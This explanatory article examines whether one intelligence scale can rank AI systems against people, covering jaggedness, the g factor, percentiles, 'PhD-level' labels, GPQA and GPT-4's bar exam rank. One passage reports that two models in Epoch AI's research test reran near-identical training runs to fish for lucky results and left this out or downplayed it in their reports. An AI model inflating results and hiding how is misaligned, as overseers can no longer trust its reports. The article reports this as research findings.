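# Whether a single intelligence scale can rank AI systems against humans

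## What a scale must do to rank machines against people

An intelligence scale ranks people, animals or machines by mental ability. Psychologists have measured people this way for over a century, most famously with IQ scores. Now that AI systems write software, pass professional exams and prove theorems, companies and journalists compare them with people, describing a system as about as smart as an undergraduate or someone with a PhD. Researchers disagree about whether any single scale can support such statements. The main difficulty is that AI abilities are very uneven by human standards.

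On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed together with the company's AI model, Claude. Many mathematicians considered the 167-year-old conjecture the most important open problem in their field. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and reports that the proof passed several independent checks. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newest public Claude, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Alpöge may not have used the version that Epoch tested, and Claude did not work alone, so the two reports are not a controlled comparison.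 Still, a reader of the first would probably rank Claude above every living mathematician, while a reader of the second would rank it below a competent office worker. According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence, a system far beyond the best humans at nearly every cognitive task that matters.

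This unevenness is usually called jaggedness, which here means that an AI system's abilities are uneven when each is compared with human ability. Because the comparison is with people, a system with equal marks on two tests is still jagged if most people find one easy and the other nearly impossible. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

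In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three then-leading models to build a web page for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write the hundreds of lines of code needed for draggable pieces, but they most often supplied invalid endgames, such as one with Black already in check and White to move. Mineault and colleagues remark that a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least make sure that the page let someone practise endgames. They expect that later models may well get this task right. Their point would still hold, because people remain bad at guessing where the next failure will come.

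Failures in newer models are harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the work, which he thought would have taken people months. However, the first version was accurate but joyless, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model identified neither problem until Mollick complained. He admits that some of this may come from a difference of taste or a vague instruction.

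### Why one number works tolerably for people

People's abilities are uneven too, but psychologists can still score them with one number because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or g, lies behind it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance (spread) in people's scores across a set of tests. It also reports that g-factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts educational attainment and job performance.

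Knowing a person's g helps predict how they will do on a test they haven't taken, but the prediction can still be well off. If g accounts for half the variance in a test, the two correlate at about 0.7, the square root of one half. Someone whose g is two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2 percent, would then be expected to score 1.4 standard deviations above average on that test, or in about the top 8 percent. The typical error of that prediction is 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a prediction made without knowing g.

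Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Some think it is a real property of the mind or brain, such as processing speed. Others, following Godfrey Thomson (1916), hold that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small processes. On this second view, g summarises the system but causes nothing in it. g is predictive on either view, but both views are about human minds, and humans have similar bodies, go through childhood and receive broadly similar schooling.

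### Why the correlation need not hold for a machine

A correlation between abilities describes the population that was tested and may not hold in another. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers without paper can almost certainly read a newspaper, but a pocket calculator multiplies faster and cannot read at all. People don't expect calculators to follow the human pattern, but they are inclined to expect it of language models because the models converse so fluently. Mineault and colleagues think that models acquire the abilities that leave rich traces in text and in benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and lack those that leave few, such as monitoring one's own work. If they are right, there is no reason for models' strengths to cluster as people's do.

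A serious objection to this is that AI models show a strong general factor of their own. In Krakauer's data on 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor accounts for 90 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), likewise found a general factor stronger than is usual in people. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because their benchmarks resembled one another, which by itself raises correlations. Krakauer adds that models are not independent draws from a natural population. Each developer builds a model to beat the last one, so later models are better than early ones at everything. Developers also train on overlapping text and aim at known benchmarks.

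The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer finds that on four benchmarks, the factor's share of the variance fell from 92 percent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent after September 2024, when models specialised for reasoning arrived. But the last period contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change in structure.

A general factor among AI models can rank the models against each other, but placing them among people requires separate evidence, even if the models' abilities are perfectly correlated. For example, three successive models might outscore 90, 95 and 99 percent of people in mathematics, but only 10, 15 and 19 percent at judging a draft report. The two abilities are almost perfectly correlated across the models, so their ranking in mathematics correctly predicts their ranking in judging drafts. Yet about four in five people would still judge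 drafts better than the third model.

An average can also hide the unevenness from people who rely on it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a practical problem, because a model that is very good on average may still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies between similar tasks and the user cannot tell which ones it handles reliably.

### Dominance, and rankings that wait on a choice of weights

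Some comparisons need no general factor. One system or person dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Suppose there are two abilities, mathematics and judging drafts, each marked from 0 to 100, and a machine gets 90 and 40. Ana gets 50 and 30, so the machine dominates her. Ben gets 60 and 70, so he is worse than the machine at mathematics but better at judging drafts, and neither dominates the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

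A full ranking requires someone to choose weights. If mathematics has weight w and drafts have weight 1 − w, the machine's total is 90w + 40(1 − w) and Ben's is 60w + 70(1 − w), so the machine ranks higher exactly when w is more than one half. An institute that wants theorems and a publisher that wants an editor could therefore rank the two in opposite orders from the same four marks without either making an error.

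People seldom dominate one another either, but where abilities correlate positively, many reasonable sets of weights give much the same order, so the choice of weights matters less. With jagged systems, that choice can decide which one ranks higher. Lee reports a case in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, drawn from Epoch AI's indices, which merge the results of many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so neither model dominates the other.

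A scale can also have weights that nobody chose. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge across many subjects, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average over all questions counts law almost six times as much as chemistry, a ratio that has no basis in any theory of intelligence.

One forum essay, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, concludes from the unevenness of AI abilities that people and AI cannot coherently share a one-dimensional scale. Its leading example was a model that produced 401 words when asked for 269. A commenter soon found a newer model that got the count right, so the argument should not rest on any particular error. Another commenter replied, more persuasively, that AI may go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything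 within five years, and that a single line would then describe the change well enough. The exact condition for this is dominance. A machine that is at least as good as every person on every ability, and better on some, ranks above them all under any positive weights. If a few exceptions remain, the ranking still holds unless most of the weight goes to those exceptions.

### Percentiles and the kinds of scale

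Most human scales rank a person against other people rather than measuring an amount of anything. A percentile, for example, is the percentage of a reference group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. The same 70 correct answers on an arithmetic paper might be the 95th percentile among ten-year-olds, the 50th among adults and the 5th among accountants. Test designers call such scores norm-referenced, and IQ is one of them. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 means that roughly 98 percent of the reference group did worse.

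A criterion-referenced score compares the work with a fixed requirement, as a driving test does, regardless of how many others pass. Epoch AI's employee standard works this way. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that meeting 65 percent of its requirements does not necessarily put a model 65 percent of the way to automating the work.

The choice of reference group for machines is unsettled. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" currently has no well-defined meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because nobody has specified the tasks, the resources or the way to combine abilities. A percentile also cannot separate two systems that both beat every member of the reference group, even if one is far better than the other.

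Their warning about the 65 percent is really a point about types of scale. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap a division of scientific concepts into classificatory, comparative and quantitative ones. "Warm" sorts things into classes, "warmer than" puts them in order, and temperature gives them numbers. Numbers come in several strengths too:

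| Scale | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and a true zero | Length in metres |

Percentiles are ordinal, so equal gaps in percentile need not be equal gaps in ability. If ability follows the usual bell curve, the gap between the 89th and 99th percentiles is more than four times as large as the gap between the 50th and 60th. IQ points do not form a ratio scale, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70, and "twice as smart as a human" has no meaning on that scale. The weighted totals for Ben and the machine also required ten marks in mathematics to be worth the same anywhere in the range, and to be exchangeable at a fixed rate for marks in judging drafts.

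### Whether the same test measures the same thing

Giving a machine a percentile assumes that the test works on machines. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures, and the evidence for it comes from testing particular people. Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

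The formal requirement is measurement invariance, which holds when equal scores mean equal ability in two different groups, here people and AI systems. Sühr and colleagues use a standard definition, which one can write as

F(X | ability = y, group) = F(X | ability = y)

where X stands for the test results and F for their probability distribution. Once someone knows the true ability of a test-taker, the news that the test-taker is a machine should make no difference to the results they expect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) sets out the usual check in three stages. The questions must group together in the same way in both populations (configural invariance), each question must be tied equally strongly to the underlying trait (metric), and test-takers with the same level of the trait must give the same answers on average (scalar).

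Language models have done badly where researchers have checked. *GYROval* (2026) reports work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include reversed items, so one item might read "I enjoy parties" and another "I avoid parties". People who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second. The correlations between the two kinds ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. A habit of answering in one direction, whatever the content, accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in the models' answers and 9 to 16 percent in people's.

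That is strong evidence about questionnaires but weaker evidence about ability tests, because a habit of agreeing does not produce correct answers in algebra. Ability tests have other problems, though. A student seeing a question for the first time has to reason through it, but a model whose training data contained the question may only have to recall the answer. Sühr and colleagues also cite models whose results change with the order of the answer options. Researchers who compare cultures disagree about how strict the requirement should be, and some think full invariance is too much to ask.

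Many claims about AI do not need invariance. For example, whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct does not depend on who or what produced it. Invariance is needed when someone infers an underlying ability from a result and then uses that ability to rank the system against people.

### The ability-difficulty model

Many attempts to put people and machines on one line use a formula from educational testing, which gives the chance of success from the gap between a test-taker's ability and a task's difficulty:

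P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and the parameter *a* sets how sharply the chance of success changes as the gap between them grows. If *a* is 1, a test-taker of ability 1 has an even chance on a task of difficulty 1, a 73 percent chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance on a task of difficulty 2. The model is very appealing because it can compare test-takers who attempted different tasks, so long as enough other results connect those tasks, and because it can use a test-taker's fitted ability to forecast the chance of success on any task with an estimated difficulty.

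The model has to assume that tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone. When *a* is the same for all tasks, a task that is harder than another for one test-taker is harder for all of them. Some versions give each task its own *a*, which lets the curves cross, but each task still has a single difficulty that applies to every test-taker. In this model, measurement invariance requires each task to be exactly as difficult for machines as for people of the same ability.

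The chess page shows what happens otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the draggable board has difficulty 2 for people and checking that a position is legal has difficulty 0. A model succeeds at the board 95 percent of the time and at the check 20 percent of the time. No single ability value fits both results. If the two tasks count equally, the best compromise is an ability of about 1.4, which predicts 35 percent success with the board and 80 percent with the check. This estimate looks plausible because it lies between the two human difficulties, but both of its predictions are badly wrong.

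A fitted score therefore needs three checks before anyone reads it as a rank among people. The first is who the reference group is, since beating schoolchildren and beating specialists are different achievements. The second is which tasks the test includes. A test made up of draggable boards would overstate the ability of the model above, and one made up of legality checks would understate it. The third and most demanding check is whether the score predicts results on abilities left out of the test, as g does, within limits, for people.

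## School-stage labels such as "PhD-level"

The best-known way to compare AI systems with people uses stages of education. An executive or forecaster says a model is like a toddler, a high-school student or someone with a PhD, and listeners infer its other abilities from the people they have met at that stage.

### Three versions of the ladder

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a "smart high schooler". For GPT-2, he shows a half-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, the best of ten attempts, and remarks that the model could barely count to five. For GPT-4, he relies heavily on school and college entrance exams, on which it beat most high-school students. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 comparisons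 therefore rest on what would have impressed an adult if a small child had done it, and only the GPT-4 comparison rests on scores that real students had also earned. Aschenbrenner concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but still finds the analogy informative.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used a similar scale in June 2024 in a talk at Dartmouth's engineering school. In remarks quoted by Digital Trends, she said GPT-3 was "maybe toddler-level" and GPT-4 was more like a smart high-schooler. She said the next couple of years would bring "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*, she expected this in "a year and a half, let's say".

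OpenAI launched GPT-5 fourteen months later, on 7 August 2025. At a briefing reported in the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a PhD-level expert". Murati had limited her forecast to specific tasks, but on the launch livestream, which PBS covered, Altman described "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand". OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), opened with the vaguer phrase "expert-level intelligence".

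| Model | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Murati, 2024 | Altman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Elementary-school pupil | Toddler | High-school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high-school student | Smart high-school student | College student |
| Later models | PhD or expert, possibly by 2027 | PhD, for specific tasks | PhD-level expert in any topic (GPT-5) |

Two leaders of the same company thus compared GPT-3 to children more than ten years apart in age, though the model had not improved between the two statements. Neither speaker based the labels on a measurement. Each may have spaced them to reserve the highest for the next model.

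This matters little at a launch event but more in Aschenbrenner's essay, because he uses the ladder to make a forecast. He estimates that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computation as training GPT-2, and that better algorithms added another factor of 10 to 100. He expected the two combined to grow by another factor of about 100,000 in the four years after GPT-4. Since the last increase of that size had taken models from preschooler to high-schooler level, he argued, the next should produce an equally large jump, perhaps to models as smart as PhDs.

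That argument needs an interval scale, but school stages can at most be put in order. Even if two increases in computation are the same size, the step from high school to a doctorate may not be as large as the step from preschool to high school, or as easy for a machine to make. Lawfare calls the high-schooler comparison the argument's first "leap of faith". Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, because he also based it on trends in computation and benchmark scores, which the school stages illustrate without adding evidence.

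### What GPQA measures

The evidence offered for the PhD label is often a score on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how it works. Specialists wrote the questions, each with four options, and tried to make them "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would not give away the answer. Other specialists, who held or were studying for PhDs in the relevant field, got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after an adjustment for errors identified later. Skilled people from outside the field, with unrestricted access to the web, spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34 percent right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

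The commonly used version is GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both of the specialists who checked it answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not. This is a sensible way to find questions that have a sound answer and require expertise. However, the checkers' own scores are not a fair human baseline, because questions they got wrong were excluded, so a fair comparison needs specialists who were not involved in the selection.

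GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored about 60 percent on GPQA, while PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80. He expected models to pass the PhDs within a generation or two, and they did. By November 2025 Google was reporting about 92 percent on Diamond for Gemini 3 Pro. That leaves only about 16 questions unsolved, so the test is no longer much use for comparing the leading models.

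These scores support the claim that leading models answer difficult closed questions in three sciences better than specialists do in their own. No individual scientist comes close to that across all three. If the sciences had equal shares of the test, a physicist who got the specialists' 65 percent in physics and the outsiders' 34 percent in the other two would score 44 percent overall. "PhD-level" therefore understates the breadth of the models' knowledge, even on the test that people cite for it. But the test covers only three sciences, which is far narrower than Altman's "anything".

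A doctorate does not indicate a specific level of ability in people either. Aschenbrenner mentions a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics and scored 40 percent on problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best models of 2024 scored over 90 percent, so a model labeled "high-schooler" did much better than a doctoral student.

### What a doctorate certifies

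After Murati's talk, a columnist for the college's student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), wished the moderator had asked what "PhD-level intelligence" means. Universities have a reasonably clear answer for people. The rules vary, but a PhD candidate normally has to make an original contribution to knowledge and defend it before examiners. This involves finding an unanswered question worth several years of work, working out what would count as an answer, and judging whether the results amount to one. Candidates also need to know their field, but that alone does not earn them the degree.

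GPQA tests PhD-level knowledge and a good deal of reasoning with it, but not the other abilities a PhD requires. Somebody else has already chosen each question and knows the answer, which is one of four options given. Hong and colleagues give general reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do useful work. Benchmark designers often aim to compare new models with old ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test, as schools prepare students for the SAT.

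By 2026 AI companies were making claims about research itself, which are easier to check than a comparison with a degree. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same release, placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two statements are compatible because a model can save researchers time without being able to replace them.

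### Two tests of open-ended research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by Epoch AI to test invention directly. The researchers asked models to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. They compared the results with a recent paper, which the models had never seen, that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

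The researchers scored each model by how much of SDPO's improvement over that existing method it could match. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 35 percent, but its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from outside the terms of the task. Correcting for both lowered the score to 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

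The write-ups were arguably worse than the methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method would eventually look good by luck, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

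Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, but they still could not make its idea work as well as its inventors had. Neither could Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. So a lack of ideas cannot be the whole explanation.

Matching SDPO is a severe standard, though, because SDPO is a published success and the comparison leaves out human projects that failed. Most doctoral students would probably also fail to match a particular good paper on demand. The models fell short of one piece of human work in one area, but the test did not measure a group of people with PhDs for comparison. Owen and Bye add that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

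The second test looks more like a thesis examination. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, further credit for computing and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. One of the agent's papers scored 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the other 1, a "Strong Reject".

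The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, and their literature reviews impressed the human authors. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents' judgement was poor, however. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same unpromising design. They finished with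 hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of resources does not explain why they kept it.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments. If anything, the agents gave up their more attractive claims too readily. The models in Epoch AI's test did the opposite and overstated negligible results. Both failed to judge what their own results were worth, a skill that is a large part of what thesis examiners look for.

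Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question in their own way. Conference reviewing is also partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below acceptance, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Zochi is a more direct counterexample. Its maker, Intology, reports that a major language-research conference accepted one of the system's papers in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a developer can submit many such papers and announce only the successes. People also helped to prepare Zochi's manuscript and answer its reviewers.

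### Where the label is too low

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, "PhD-level" has become an understatement. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must set *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods reduce this to about 2^(δn), where δ is some fraction below 1, and the hypothesis states that δ cannot go below a certain positive limit. Its disproof means that δ can be as small as one likes.

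Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for more than twenty years to argue that many other problems cannot be solved much faster. A doctoral student who overturned it would be famous, and very few people with PhDs ever settle a question that important. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few weeks later exceeds "PhD-level" by even more.

The trend in mathematics is harder to measure than these cases suggest. In August, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős appeared to be being solved faster than before, but it had difficulty establishing the earlier rate. It found no clear acceleration across seven long-running optimisation efforts, including file compression and computer chess.

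Timing may partly explain why models could disprove a famous hypothesis yet write a paper that deserves a "Strong Reject", since the mathematical results came later and perhaps from stronger models. But the tasks also differ. People had already chosen the exponential time hypothesis as a question and stated it exactly, and anyone competent can check whether an argument refutes it. In the machine-learning projects, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when they had found one. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that agents have beaten human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed numerical target. Even on such tasks, the gains can come from recombining known ideas. In autonomous research runs by the company Prime Intellect, no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

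### Which uses survive

The defence of school-stage labels is that they tell the public something true in familiar words. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), for example, described AI as moving from high-schooler to college graduate to "mediocre Ph.D. student" so fast that people could miss the implications. Few readers know what 60 percent on GPQA means, but those who concluded from the article that models were improving quickly and would soon affect expert work were better informed than those who ignored it.

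Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objected to the phrase at a conference in September 2025, calling talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense. He said models had some abilities at that level, but a general intelligence would need to perform at it in every area, and chatbots could still make mistakes in high-school mathematics or simple counting if someone phrased the question a certain way. As the head of an OpenAI competitor, he had a commercial reason to object, and his mathematical examples are now outdated. But the research tests of 2026 support his main point, that the models' performance is inconsistent.

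The label is harmless when the speaker can replace it with a claim about how a model compares with a specific group of people on a specific test, such as "This model beats specialists with PhDs at answering hard questions in their own field." Murati's "for specific tasks" at least leaves room for such a claim, while Altman's "in anything" is too broad. People can use the ladder of school stages as shorthand for the trend that newer models are better than older ones, but not to predict how large the next step will be or when it will come.

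The label "PhD-level" is most misleading as a guide to whether a model can do a researcher's job. An employer who sees a PhD on an application assumes the applicant has many skills that no exam has tested, such as judging whether a study is finished or needs another month. That assumption is usually safe because the applicant had to do this to get the degree, but a model can score 92 percent on GPQA Diamond without ever having done it.

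## Human exam percentiles

An exam percentile has a firmer basis than a label such as "PhD-level" because it compares a model's score with people's scores on the same exam. But its meaning still depends on the choice of reference group and on whether the exam measures the same abilities in models as in people.

### From a raw score to a percentile

An examiner converts a mark to a percentile using a table of the reference group's marks. Where many candidates have similar marks, a moderate difference in marks produces a large difference in rank. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) gives an example from a 2021 exam for plastic surgeons in training. GPT-3.5 answered 51 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 78 percent, which put them at the 3rd and 97th percentiles of 1,255 trainees.

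Tied scores limit how high a percentile can go. GPT-4 earned the top mark in AP Biology, an exam for US high-school students, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed it at only the 85th percentile, because 15 percent of candidates get that mark.

A model's percentile also depends on the marking rules. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight models among real candidates for Vietnam's school-leaving exam, using the marking rules and mark distributions published by the education ministry. Some questions contain four statements to judge true or false, and three correct judgements earn only half the marks. On the 2025 history exam, this rule put Qwen3.5-27B, a freely downloadable model, at the 77th percentile of 481,293 candidates. Proportional marking, which gives three-quarters of the marks for three correct judgements, would have put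 it at the 90th.

Exams also vary in difficulty from year to year. A mark of 6 out of 10 in Economics and Law beat 8 percent of candidates in 2025 and 74 percent in 2026. One model's percentiles can also vary widely between subjects. On the 2025 exams, Qwen3.5-27B beat 99.95 percent of candidates in mathematics but only 77 percent in history. A weaker model, InternVL3.5-8B, ranged from the 18th percentile to the 98th.

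### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The technical report gave GPT-4's score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5's as 213, at about the 10th. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice test and 140 on the essays and other written tasks, each of which counts for half the marks. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the top-10% claim.

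Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for GPT-4's percentile in OpenAI's report. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, but the researchers who ran the simulated exam said in a footnote that they used a chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for a similar exam, and its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. However, most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and the median score was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July.

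Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's rank in three stronger groups. For everyone who sat the exam in July, he used an Illinois chart from 2018. For first-time candidates no chart existed, so he assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. He took its average, 287.6, from published data and calculated its standard deviation as

σ = (x − μ)/z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the average and z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the share of candidates who failed would lie. He took the pass mark and pass rate from New York. For people who had passed, he removed every score below 270, the most common pass mark.

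The table gives his estimates for GPT-4, with those for GPT-3.5 in brackets.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 (2) | 95 (10) | 69 (1) |
| July candidates | 68 (1) | 86 (7) | 48 (0) |
| First-time candidates | 62 (2) | 79 (6) | 42 (0) |
| Those who passed | 45 (0) | 69 (0) | 15 (0) |

Simple arithmetic links the last two rows. If GPT-4 beat a share p of first-time candidates and a share f of them failed, its percentile among those who passed is (p − f)/(1 − f). With p at 0.62 and f at 0.31, that comes to 0.45. (Martínez's abstract says 48th, which is the figure his conversion table gives for a score of 300.)

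Each row is a different comparison. "Top 10%" is roughly right for February candidates, but few readers would have guessed that they were the comparison group. The 15th percentile is the relevant figure for comparing GPT-4's legal writing with that of qualified lawyers. Even so, the improvement over GPT-3.5 is large in the last row and very large in all the others.

The instructions given to GPT-4 also changed its rank. When Martínez gave it the multiple-choice questions with almost no instructions, it scored about 150, which is the 70th percentile of July candidates, the 64th of first-timers and the 48th of those who passed. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it scored about 164, which is the 95th, 87th and 82nd percentile of the same groups.

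The mark for the written half is less certain. The graders had no official marking guide and no training in grading bar exams. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers from Maryland whose marks were unpublished. At first they also knew whose work they were grading, although independent lawyers who later graded samples blind gave equal or higher marks. Martínez calculates that a written mark nine points lower would have put GPT-4 at the 31st percentile of July candidates on that half, the 24th of first-timers and below the 5th of those who passed.

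The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* His estimates rest on assumptions. For example, to get the 15th percentile, he assumes that everyone who does badly on the written half fails the whole exam, which he admits is implausible. He doesn't dispute that GPT-4 passed, since its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

Bar exam percentiles compare models with a large group of people, despite confusion over which group to use. Many AI benchmarks also compare models with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, but provide little detail about how it was obtained. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated the resolution of people's screens and one stated a time limit. Readers of the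 other 48 cannot tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how the human test differed from the model's, or to explain why there is no human baseline.

### Why an exam valid for people may not be valid for a model

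No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* argues that a mark matters only for the conclusions it supports. It gives the example of a candidate who has seen the exam paper the night before, whom examiners disqualify whatever their mark. That mark no longer supports the usual conclusions. The same problem, known as contamination, can affect an AI model's mark, because the model may have seen the questions during training.

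In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorized solutions from its training data, which ended in September 2021. On easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. When they tried easy problems from different weeks of 2021, it regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

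OpenAI checked its exams for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. They think the bar exam was probably an exception, because OpenAI's collaborators seem to have prepared a new one.

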